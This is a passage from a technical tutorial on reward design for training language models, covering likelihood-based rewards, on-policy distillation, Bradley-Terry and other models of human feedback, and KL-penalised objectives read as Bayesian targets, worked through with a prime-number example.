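so training reduces half the Brier score. (Using the group's own average as the baseline shrinks the update by a factor of 31/32.) The reward contains q, so it moves with the model, and the result depends on holding it constant in differentiation. For the 70% event, the frozen version settles at a stated probability of 0.70. Maximising the expected reward itself would lead to 0.60.

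Gan and colleagues compared this variant with a supervised loss, the sum of cross-entropy and the Brier score, on 10,027 test questions. On harder or reworded versions of the training tasks, the calibration error was 0.129 for the reward and 0.149 for the loss, a difference smaller than either standard deviation over three training runs (0.047 and 0.031). The overall errors, 0.076 and 0.093, are stronger evidence because the reward had the lower error in all three runs. Accuracy was about the same (71.7% and 72.0%), but the reward-trained model gave a firm answer to 21.6% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 17.5% under the supervised loss. The two methods differ in both sampling and the use of cross-entropy, so the better calibration may not come from learning by reward.

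### The likelihood of a reference answer

Log-probabilities can reward sampled text as well. Data for mathematics often contain a final answer but no reasoning that leads to it. The model can sample a chain of reasoning z and earn the log-probability it then gives to the reference answer a*:

r(x, z) = log π(a*|x, z)

Here the model's own distribution scores an answer from the data, and the credit goes to the model's reasoning. Training needs neither a sampled answer nor a checking program. The gradient, which Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, take from earlier work, has two terms:

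∇J = E[log π(a*|x, z) ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(a*|x, z)], with z drawn from π

The gradient has two terms, a policy gradient on the reasoning and a fine-tuning step on the reference answer. Any reward that contains the model's parameters produces both. This method keeps both terms, so it performs gradient ascent on an actual objective.

That objective is a lower bound on log π(a*|x), the log-probability of the answer over all possible reasoning, because an average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average. If two equally likely chains give the answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the objective is −1.20, while the true log-probability is log 0.5 = −0.69. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) treats the reasoning as a hidden variable that makes the answer more likely. Its method, JEPO, tightens the bound by averaging the answer's probability over several chains before taking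 the logarithm.

VeriFree, the method in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025), uses the probability π(a*|x, z) as the reward, without taking its logarithm. This equals the average reward from sampling an answer and checking whether it exactly matches the reference. If a question asks for any prime and the reference is "29", reasoning that leads to "31" earns almost no reward, although 31 is also correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checking, notes that adding equivalent answers helped VeriFree only slightly.

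Two other variants make the reward depend less on the reference answer's exact wording. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens, because their product was noisy and could change sharply with a synonym. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) has the model write its own answer first, then uses the expected probability of the reference answer given the model's answer. This gives partial credit to answers close in meaning to the reference.

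Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared most of these rewards on two 3-billion-parameter models. The figures below are for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on short answers from the MATH benchmark and long proofs from NuminaMath. Perplexity is the exponential of the reference answer's average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better.

| | Correct-or-not reward | Log-probability | Probability (VeriFree) | Fine-tuning, no reasoning |
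|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, most likely answer correct (%) | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 14.4 |
| MATH, sampled answer correct (%) | 41.4 | 34.7 | 41.4 | 10.0 |
| MATH, perplexity | 13.9 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| Proofs, perplexity | – | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.04 |
| Proofs, reasoning length (tokens) | – | 9 | 470 | 5 |

(The accuracy of the fine-tuned model says little about cross-entropy, since that model had to answer without reasoning.)

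The first three rows fit the 70% example. The correct-or-not reward pushes probability onto the most likely answer, so sampling is almost as accurate as always taking that answer. The log-probability reward keeps some probability on the alternatives, which improves perplexity but makes sampled answers less accurate. The loss of accuracy was greater on DeepScaleR, a larger set of problems, where 18.0% of sampled answers were correct with the log-probability reward and 28.5% with the correct-or-not reward.

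On proofs, the plain probability is useless as a reward because it is close to zero for long texts, as the whole-answer weights were in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Training with VeriFree left the perplexity unchanged. The model did learn from the log-probability reward, but its reasoning shrank to about nine tokens, including formatting, and the result was no better than fine-tuning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter reasoning went with a higher log-probability for the reference answer, which may have started the shortening. Penalties that kept the reasoning long made the results worse. They also point out that in JEPO's original experiments, which trained for about ten times as long, it eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers.

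### A second model's log-probability

Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, do without reference answers. The model being trained writes a response y, and a frozen second model φ, the verifier, scores it:

r(x, y) = (1/m) log φ(y|x), where m is the number of tokens

The verifier's distribution scores the generator's output. (In training, each token gets its own log-probability as a reward.) Since φ never changes, this is a fixed reward in the full sense, and it inherits the optimum of one. Gorbett and Shirazi describe the method as minimising the reverse KL divergence up to an entropy term. For the total log-probability, the exact relation is

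E[log φ(y|x)] = −KL(π‖φ) − H(π), with y drawn from π

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of its spread. The entropy term matters. If φ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, minimising the divergence alone reproduces those probabilities, but maximising the reward leads to a model that always says "29". A KL penalty towards the initial model, which Gorbett and Shirazi also use, works against this collapse. They did not see one, though they did not test long training runs.

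They trained small generators, of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, after discarding its preference labels. Two language models judged the responses to 805 other prompts. The trained models won between 52.5% and 71.4% of comparisons with the models they were trained from, counting ties as half a win. Against a model trained from the same base with DPO, which learns directly from preference comparisons, the win rate was 44.0%, a moderate loss that the paper describes as a match.

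A control experiment makes the smaller gains hard to interpret. For one generator, Gorbett and Shirazi replaced the verifier with a network of random weights, and the trained model still won 55.8% of comparisons with its starting point. With real verifiers, that generator won about 59% to 70%, so the verifiers' probabilities carry information. Gains of two to five points on the other generators are no larger than the control's. Unsurprising text can also be wrong, and a verifier that makes the same mistake about 27 will reward it.

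### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation puts the missing entropy term back. A student model writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model π_T scores every token of it. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the reward for the token at position t as

r_t = log π_T(y_t|x, y₁, …, y_{t−1}) − log π(y_t|x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The reward r_t is the teacher's log-probability for the student's t-th token minus the student's own. Given the preceding tokens, the average of r_t over the student's next token is the negative of the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher. As with a KL penalty, treating r_t as a constant does not change the expected gradient, even though r_t depends on the student's parameters.

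Suppose the student is the reference policy from the prime-number example. The teacher writes 2 as the first digit with probability 0.95, and after a 2 it writes 9 with probability 0.9.

| Sampled answer | Reward for first digit | Reward for second digit |
|---|---|---|
| "27" | 0.05 | −1.90 |
| "29" | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| "31" | −0.69 | 0 |

The rewards show that the mistake in "27" is in the second digit, whereas a correct-or-not reward would be the same for both digits. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes this dense credit as the advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward often arrives only at the end. Conventional distillation also provides a signal at every token, but it trains the student on the teacher's behaviour rather than the student's own attempts.

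Computing the divergence exactly requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes two versions that need less computation, one using only the student's most probable tokens and the other using only the sampled token. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the sampled-token update is correct on average when the preceding tokens are held fixed. The update leaves out the effect of an early token on the text that the student later has to continue.

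*The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) splits the reward differently, by adding and subtracting the log-probability of an arbitrary reference model π₀. It shows that distillation is reinforcement learning with the reward log π_T − log π₀ and an equally weighted KL penalty toward π₀. Giving the reward more weight pushes the student past the teacher, in the direction in which the teacher differs from the reference. For example, after a first digit of 2, the reference writes 9 with probability 0.33 and the teacher with probability 0.90. Doubling the reward's weight raises the student's target probability for 9 to 0.994.

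The reward from the teacher does not measure correctness. In the third row of the table, "31" is correct but earns −0.69. Moving closer to the teacher can also lower the student's pass rate. Starting with 2 works for the teacher because it usually continues with 9, but the student continues with 7 two times in three. If the student copied only the teacher's first digit, its pass rate would fall from 0.40 to 0.37. Learning the second digit as well would raise the pass rate above 0.40, if the student can learn it.

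*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proves that on-policy distillation can raise or lower the expected task reward, depending on the advantages of the teacher's actions. It proposes weighting each of those actions by how much it changes the student's chance of success. The student's chance of a correct answer is 0.40 on average, 0.33 after the digit 2, and 1 after the digit 3. The weights are therefore −0.07 and 0.60, so the student would learn to write 3 more often, although the teacher rarely does.

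## Human comparisons and ratings as evidence about a reward

A teacher model provides a log-probability for every token the student writes. A person who reads the answer "29" provides much less information, perhaps a thumbs-up or a score of 4 out of 5. A developer can use that rating directly as the reward r(x,y), or treat it as evidence about an unobserved reward and estimate that reward from many such ratings.

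Using the score directly causes problems when people grade against their expectations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) cites evidence that people do this when they reward and punish a learner. Suppose a person's score is the quality of the answer (1 for a prime, 0 otherwise) minus the average quality she expects from the current model. The answer "29" then scores 0.6 when the pass rate is 0.4, but only 0.1 when it is 0.9. Every model's average score is zero, so average scores can't be used to tell which of two models is better. The policy gradient would still be right on average, because the expectation acts as a baseline. But a reward model trained on scores from both stages would have to fit both 0.6 and 0.1 for the same answer to the same prompt.

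### The Bradley-Terry model

Treating judgements as evidence requires a rule that connects the hidden reward to what people say. For comparisons, the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, the source of the σ in the reward model's loss. One derivation assumes that a person perceives each answer's reward with a random error, e for y and e′ for y′, and picks whichever answer seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a long right tail), their difference follows the logistic distribution, whose cumulative probability is σ. Therefore

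P(y beats y′) = P(e′ − e < r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

Solving for the rewards gives

r(x,y) − r(x,y′) = log [P(y beats y′) / P(y′ beats y)]

so a difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds. Gaps therefore add up, which makes the model a testable claim about people. If 73% prefer y to y′ (a gap of 1) and 73% prefer y′ to y″, then 88% must prefer y to y″.

Now suppose that people prefer y to y′ in a fraction f of comparisons, and let d be the fitted gap. The cross-entropy loss on this pair is then

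−f log σ(d) − (1 − f) log(1 − σ(d))

The derivative of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − f, so the best fit makes the predicted frequency of winning, σ(d), equal to the observed frequency, f. If everyone prefers y, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so developers need an extra penalty to keep the rewards finite. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so we cannot tell from comparisons whether both answers are excellent or both are terrible.

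### Reward-rational choice

Jeon and colleagues generalise this to almost anything a person does in response to a machine. They wrote about robots, whose outputs are sequences of movements, but the scheme also works for answers to a prompt. It has three parts:

- The choice set 𝒞 contains the options the person chose from, whether or not anyone listed them.
- The grounding function ψ maps each option to an output, or to a distribution over outputs. Without it, an option such as "thumbs-up" would have no reward, because r is defined only for outputs.
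- The likelihood makes options with a higher reward exponentially more probable:

P(c | r, 𝒞) = exp(λ E_ψ(c)[r(x,y)]) / Σ exp(λ E_ψ(c′)[r(x,y)])

The sum runs over all options c′ in the choice set, and each average is over the outputs that the option stands for. The parameter λ measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she becomes almost certain to choose the best. Jeon and colleagues write β for λ, but here β is already the strength of the KL penalty. They derive the formula by assuming that her choices are as random as possible, given that they fall short of the best by a fixed average amount.

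Bayes' rule then turns the likelihood into a probability for each candidate reward function. If several judgements are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, so a developer can combine different kinds of feedback. The table applies this to three kinds, omitting x for brevity.

| Signal | Choice set | Grounding | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| y wins a comparison with y′ | y and y′ | Each answer stands for itself | σ(λ[r(y) − r(y′)]) |
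| A person writes y as an example | All possible answers | Each answer stands for itself | exp(λr(y)) / Σ exp(λr(y″)) |
| A person gives y a +1 | +1 and −1 | +1 stands for y, −1 for the expected answer ŷ | σ(λ[r(y) − r(ŷ)]) |

With λ = 1, the comparison row is the Bradley-Terry model. The data determine only the product of λ and r, so a reliable rater who sees small differences looks the same as an unreliable rater who sees large ones.

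The negative logarithm of the example row is the cross-entropy loss for a policy proportional to exp(λr), so fine-tuning on examples can be treated as estimating a fixed reward. This is compatible with the linearity argument because training here fits the reward to the data and does not maximise its expected value. If 70% of the examples are "29" and 30% are "31", the estimated reward for "29" is higher than that for "31" by log(7/3)/λ, or 0.85 at λ = 1.

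The likelihood for an example assumes that the person who wrote "29" also considered "31" and rejected it, so a cross-entropy step on "29" lowers the score of "31". If she had considered only "27" and "29", her example would provide no evidence about "31". Jeon and colleagues warn that when the options a person chose from are not listed, it is easy to assume the wrong ones, which makes the inferred reward less accurate.

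For rewards and punishments, suppose that r is 1 for a prime and 0 otherwise, with λ = 1. A person who expects "27" gives "29" a +1 with probability 0.73. If she later expects a prime such as "31" instead, the probability falls to 0.50. Under the likelihood, the probability falls because her expectations changed, but someone who took the scores literally would conclude that "29" had become a worse answer. Nobody usually records what she expected, so the developer has to model that too.

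Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, compared the sets of rewards that remain consistent with different kinds of feedback, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity when each kind of feedback was limited to five queries, but comparisons left the least when feedback was unlimited. Suppose the best answer to a question is "29". A perfect demonstration implies that "29" is at least as good as every other answer, while a comparison gives a single inequality. But one comparison can show whether "27" is a better answer than "banana", which no number of perfect demonstrations would show.

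### Absolute ratings

A score from 1 to 10 does not fit the scheme so easily. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, define its choice set as the rated output paired with every possible score. For the grounding, they list the rated output itself. Every score then stands for the same output, and the likelihood of a 7 is

P(7 | r) = exp(λr(x,y)) / [10 exp(λr(x,y))] = 1/10

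The reward cancels out of the choice rule, so a score of 7 is as likely as a score of 2, whatever the answer's reward. Metz and colleagues link the score to the reward with the constraint r(x,y) = score, an assumption that does not follow from the choice rule.

A likelihood for ratings has to describe how people report scores. For example, the probability of a score v could be proportional to exp(−λ(v − r(x,y))²), so that people usually report a number close to the hidden reward r(x,y). On a continuous, unbounded scale, maximum likelihood is then equivalent to least squares, the loss Metz and colleagues use for ratings. This model requires the hidden reward to have the same units as the rating scale for every rater and every prompt.

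Their experiments compared six types of feedback on ten control tasks, including simulated walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. The types were ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for clusters of similar situations, and comparisons between such clusters. A program generated all the feedback. It rated short stretches of behaviour by sorting their true returns into ten bins of equal width, and it compared stretches using the same returns, skipping near-ties. Each reward model learned from 10,000 items of feedback, and a new agent then trained on its rewards.

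The two cluster-based types of feedback usually gave the best results, but demonstrations were best for a simulated swimmer. On three tasks, agents trained on some of the types matched the expert, but on others they did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. When Metz and colleagues added noise, rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than rewards learned from clusters did. However, this correlation did not predict the agent's performance well. On one walking task, agents came close to the expert with a reward that correlated weakly with the true one. Averaging the six reward models matched the best single type on one task but was no better than average on another.

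Metz and colleagues conclude that the results challenge the presumed superiority of comparisons. For ratings this conclusion goes too far, because the program computed the scores from the true reward, which guaranteed that the added assumption held, apart from rounding. The study could not test the usual argument for comparisons, that people cannot give consistent scores, because it had no human raters. It also had no language models.

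### What comparisons leave out

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Annotators scored two answers on five-point scales, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale misses real differences.

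A forced choice hides real ties. In 22% of the pairs, the annotators' preferences averaged out to about zero, and Wang and colleagues dropped these pairs from training as unreliable. But people who have to choose between "29" and "31" should split evenly, and that even split is the evidence that they are equally good answers.

They then trained reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model has to score the better of two answers higher. Two of their losses use the stated strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3. The margin loss is −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the reward gap, and it requires a larger gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss is −m log σ(Δ), so a preference of strength 3 counts three times as much as one of strength 1.

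| Training data and loss | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, least squares | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

Differences of a few tenths of a point are hard to distinguish from chance on a test of this size. The larger gaps suggest that plain comparisons lose some information, and that recording the strength of each preference recovers most of it.

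There is also a theoretical reason to want the strength of each preference. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm can always find the best available model from comparisons that record only which answer is better. Suppose two models differ on two prompts. One avoids a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, and the other has better style on the second. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt, but one cares more about the medical error and the other about style. Their comparison data are identical, so any algorithm returns the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model.

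The proof depends on no available model giving the best answer to both prompts. If a model could give the best answer to every prompt, the order of the answers would be enough. Conflicts between prompts occur in real training. In one run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the overall loss fell while the loss on 27% of the validation prompts rose.

Bradley-Terry infers the size of the gap between two answers from how often one beats the other. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would almost unanimously reject both a spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice, so the model would give the two gaps equal importance. This is because, in the derivation from random errors, the gap is measured in units of the rater's error, and raters rarely miss an obvious spelling mistake. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of any two answers, so they provide no frequency from which to infer the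 gap.

Their alternative is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five people gave such amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, without actually paying. The reward is a least-squares fit to the amounts. In a small test, annotators chose between two models that differed on only three prompts. Training on the amounts favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on plain comparisons. In a full-scale test, both methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Training on the amounts did better when each pair was weighted by its amount (56.7%, compared with 52.8%), while plain comparisons did better on style. As the theory predicts, using the amounts changes the trade-off between prompts rather than improving the answers to all of them.

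Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley-Terry because they do not follow a logistic distribution. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bradley-Terry restricts the errors in repeated judgements of one pair, while the spread of amounts over thousands of pairs also depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

The amounts in this study and the strengths in *HelpSteer2-Preference* are graded comparisons, since each describes a pair of answers. Ratings of single answers also give the overall level, for instance that all the answers to a prompt are bad. In training on a fixed set of prompts, this level does not affect the average update, because it cancels like a baseline. The average update still depends on how large the gaps between answers to one prompt are relative to the gaps for other prompts.

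### Raters who disagree

Everything so far assumes that one reward function lies behind all the judgements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when judgements also depend on something the reward model does not receive as input, which they call hidden context. It could be the rater's identity, the instructions she followed or facts that only she knew. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to the pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. (The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.)

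The proof is short if every pair is equally common in the data and the reward model can fit any function. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero for an answer y gives

Σ P(y beats y′) = Σ σ(r̂(x,y) − r̂(x,y′))

where both sums run over the other answers and r̂ is the fitted reward. The left side is the answer's observed total of wins. The right side grows with r̂(x,y), so answers with more wins get higher rewards. (A penalty that keeps the rewards finite does not change the order.)

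Suppose a prompt asks where a group should eat. Sixty per cent of raters rank a steakhouse first, a pizzeria second and a salad bar third. The other 40% are vegetarians, who rank the pizzeria first, the salad bar second and the steakhouse last. The steakhouse beats each rival 60% of the time. The pizzeria beats the steakhouse 40% of the time and the salad bar always, so it wins 70% of the time on average. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for the pizzeria, 1.24 for the steakhouse and 0 for the salad bar. They predict that 58% of raters prefer the pizzeria to the steakhouse, but 40% do.

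The pizzeria wins only because the salad bar is in the data, though many people would call it a sensible compromise. Without the salad bar, the steakhouse would come out ahead by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The steak eaters could also make the steakhouse win by dishonestly ranking the pizzeria last, which would cut the pizzeria's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to misreport is a known weakness of the Borda count.

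With only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users are too well off to need the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes the answer 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. The average effect is +3.2, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the fitted reward is 1.39 lower for the answer that mentions it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons cannot recover the order of the average utilities. A least-squares fit to the utilities themselves would recover it if people reported them honestly on a common scale. They also warn that averaging favours whoever has the most extreme preferences.

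Except with unusual distributions, disagreement does not distort the ranking when individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The advice about the grant violates this condition because opinions about it vary far more than opinions about most other advice. If the developer can include the user's income in the context x, one reward function is again enough. Otherwise, r(x,y) has no single correct value.

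Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset in which some raters had compared answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52.4% of the prompts after training on the helpfulness data, 3.7% after training on the harmlessness data, and 25.1% after training on both. They also trained a model that estimates a range of rewards for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that range reduced the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model trained on both.

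### Raters who make the same mistake

The parameter λ allows for random mistakes but not shared ones, because changing it scales the gap between two rewards without changing the gap's sign. If 60% of raters believe that 27 is prime and prefer it to 29, the fitted reward for "27" is 0.41 higher than for "29", and more comparisons would only make that estimate more precise.

Some biases come from how the answers are presented. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second answers, or that annotators favoured what they had read last. Randomising the order cancels the effect of reading order on average. It doesn't remove a preference for long or flattering answers, because length and flattery are properties of the answer y, and a reward model can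 learn to reward them. To correct such a bias, the developer has to model the annotators' error. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the human can produce a worse reward than one written by hand.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, but two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward function fits this pattern, because r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C) imply r(A) > r(C), as *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes. All three answers have the same Borda count, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives them equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair.

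Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, do without the reward and learn the log-odds of each comparison directly. Their model gives each answer a list of numbers. In the simplest version the list has two entries, and the log-odds that answer v beats answer w are

s(v, w) = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁

If the second entry is 1 for every answer, s equals v₁ − w₁, which gives the Bradley-Terry model with v₁ as the reward. If the answers are instead arrows of length 1, s is the sine of the angle from v to w. Three answers whose arrows are 120 degrees apart then form a cycle in which each beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or 70% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of answers, longer lists can represent any table of log-odds in which swapping two answers reverses the sign.

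On cyclic data they constructed, their model was almost perfectly accurate, while Bradley-Terry did no better than guessing. This shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't show how often cycles occur in real preferences. Their model also beat Bradley-Terry on RewardBench, but cycles are unlikely to explain that result, because each RewardBench task has only one pair of answers.

Without a reward, training needs a different objective. One option that Zhang and colleagues describe is to maximise the probability of beating a fixed opponent policy μ. This brings back a fixed reward, namely

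r(x,y) = E[P(y beats y′)], with y′ drawn from μ

If μ picks all answers equally often, this reward is the Borda count again.

The other option is a game in which the policy maximises its probability of winning against the opponent hardest for it to beat. In the circular example, a policy that always gives the same answer loses two thirds of the time to some opponent, while a policy that gives all three answers equally often wins half the time against any opponent. By the linearity argument, no fixed reward has that mixture as its only optimum. In the restaurant example, the game's solution is to always recommend the steakhouse, because it beats every rival 60% of the time. The vegetarians then always get their last choice. Removing the reward therefore replaces the Borda count with a rule that lets a majority prevail, but it does not settle how to weigh conflicting preferences.

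The preference function can still count as a fixed reward if the context includes the rival answer. The policy's average reward then depends on where the rival answers come from. In the game, the opponent changes in response to the policy, so the policy maximises a win rate whose definition changes during training, much as in Zahavy and colleagues' contest between a policy and a reward.

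## Rewards with a KL penalty as target distributions

Most developers avoid a moving opponent by keeping the reward fixed and subtracting the KL penalty. For one context, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π₀), with y drawn from π

When the objective is expected reward alone, a mixture of answers is never the only optimum. Adding the KL penalty makes the optimum unique, and that optimum is a mixture whenever the reference policy gives more than one answer positive probability.

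### The optimum and its proof

Define a distribution that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the reward:

p_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [p_β(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now substitute this into J and write the penalty as β E[log(π/π₀)]. The reference policy cancels, leaving

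J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖p_β)

Only the last term depends on the policy, so maximising J means minimising the reverse divergence from p_β. The two objectives are equivalent in the strongest sense, so the result also holds for models that can represent only some distributions. The best policy for such a model is the distribution it can represent with the smallest reverse divergence from p_β, which Dymetman calls a projection onto the target. The proof requires β > 0 and a finite Z, and Z is finite whenever the reward has an upper bound.

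In the prime-number example, let the reward be 1 for "29" and "31" and 0 for "27", with β = 0.5. The exponentials are e² = 7.39 for the correct answers and 1 for the wrong one. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.60 for "27", 2.22 for "29" and 0.74 for "31". Dividing these products by their sum, 3.56, gives target probabilities of 0.17, 0.62 and 0.21.

| Policy (A, B, C) | Expected reward | KL from π₀ | KL from target | J |
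|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.400 |
| Target: 0.17, 0.62, 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.634 |
| Only correct answers: 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.185 | 0.542 |
| Always "29": 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.473 | 0.398 |

In every row, J is 0.634 minus half the divergence from the target. A model that always answers "29" gets the full reward, but its J is slightly lower than the untrained model's.

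The reward multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), here from 0.67 to 4.93. What this means for the pass rate depends on where the model starts. Dymetman calculates that a target pass rate of 90% needs β = 0.23 if the reference policy is right 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it is right half the time. He suggests that developers choose the pass rate and derive β from it, since β has no obvious meaning by itself. (A single β for all prompts asks for different pass rates on different prompts.)

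### The Bayesian reading

The target has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the target as a Bayesian posterior. Let G be the event that an answer is good, and suppose P(G|x,y) = exp(r(x,y)/β). Then p_β(y|x) is P(y|x,G), the reference policy's distribution over answers given that the answer is good.

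The objective follows too, since moving the logarithm inside an average never raises the value:

log P(G|x) = log Σ π(y|x) [P(G|x,y) π₀(y|x)/π(y|x)] ≥ E[log P(G|x,y)] − KL(π‖π₀)

The right-hand side is J/β, and the left-hand side exceeds it by exactly KL(π‖p_β). Variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior distribution, maximises such a bound.

A probability cannot exceed 1, so this reading requires that no reward exceed 0. The reward of 1 in the example would give a probability of 7.39. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the context fixes this, making the likelihoods 1 for a correct answer and 0.135 for a wrong one. The target stays the same because Z changes by the same factor as the likelihoods. This fix requires the rewards to have an upper limit. Subtracting 2 would also work, so the reward determines only the ratios between the likelihoods.

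For the target to be a belief and not merely a formula of the right shape, exp(r/β) must also be the actual probability of some event. The checking program correctly rules out 27 as a prime, yet at β = 0.5 the likelihood assigns "27" a 13.5% probability of being good. A developer who adjusts β until the benchmark results look right is not estimating that probability. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view gives little guidance on such settings and does not yet explain why, in human-feedback training, expected reward is observed to grow roughly in line with the square root of the divergence from the initial model.

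Treating a reward with a KL penalty as a target distribution is useful in practice because it separates the choice of target from the method of approximating it. Training is one such method. Another is to sample from the reference policy, keep every "29" and "31", keep "27" with probability 0.135, and discard the rest. The answers that are kept follow the target exactly, and each requires about two samples.

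Korbak and colleagues also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework for fine-tuning. They argue that maximising reward without a penalty degrades the text, while methods that minimise a forward divergence from a similar target work well without being equivalent to reward maximisation. This is a reasonable argument about which description generalises, but the reward description of the penalised objective is still correct, because the identity holds in both directions.

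### Ratings as part of the context

Human raters observe G, which is unobserved in the Bayesian reading. With their ratings, the developer can reach the same kind of target without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Suppose people rate answers sampled from the reference policy as good or bad. The developer puts the rating into the context, so that each training example consists of the prompt, the word "good" or "bad", and the answer, and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. The best fit in the context "good" is the distribution of the answers that received that rating:

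P(y|x, good) = π₀(y|x) P(good|x,y) / P(good|x)

After training, the developer always asks for "good". Suppose raters call "27" good 10% of the time and each of the primes, "29" and "31", good 80% of the time. Multiplying these rates by the answers' prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 0.06, 0.24 and 0.08. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.38, gives the model's new probabilities of 0.16 for "27", 0.63 for "29" and 0.21 for "31".

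Comparing the two formulas shows that the targets coincide when

r(x,y) = β log P(good|x,y)

At β = 0.5 the rewards are −1.15 for "27" and −0.11 for each prime. This gap of 1.04 is close to the gap of 1 in the earlier example, which is why the two targets are so similar. Korbak and colleagues give a related example. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the target of training with β = 1 is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

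The match depends on where the rated answers come from. If people wrote them, the writers' distribution replaces π₀. Lowering β with the reward fixed also has no counterpart in conditioning unless the developer has more ratings. Halving β squares the likelihood, which corresponds to conditioning on two independent raters both calling the answer good. Requiring both ratings would cut the probability of "27" from 0.16 to 0.02, though by less if the raters share a mistake.

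### A target and a divergence

The training signals now have a common form with two parts, a target distribution and a measure of distance from it.

| Signal | Target distribution | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Example text, cross-entropy | The data distribution | Forward |
| Ratings in the context, cross-entropy | π₀(y\|x) P(good\|x,y) / P(good\|x) | Forward |
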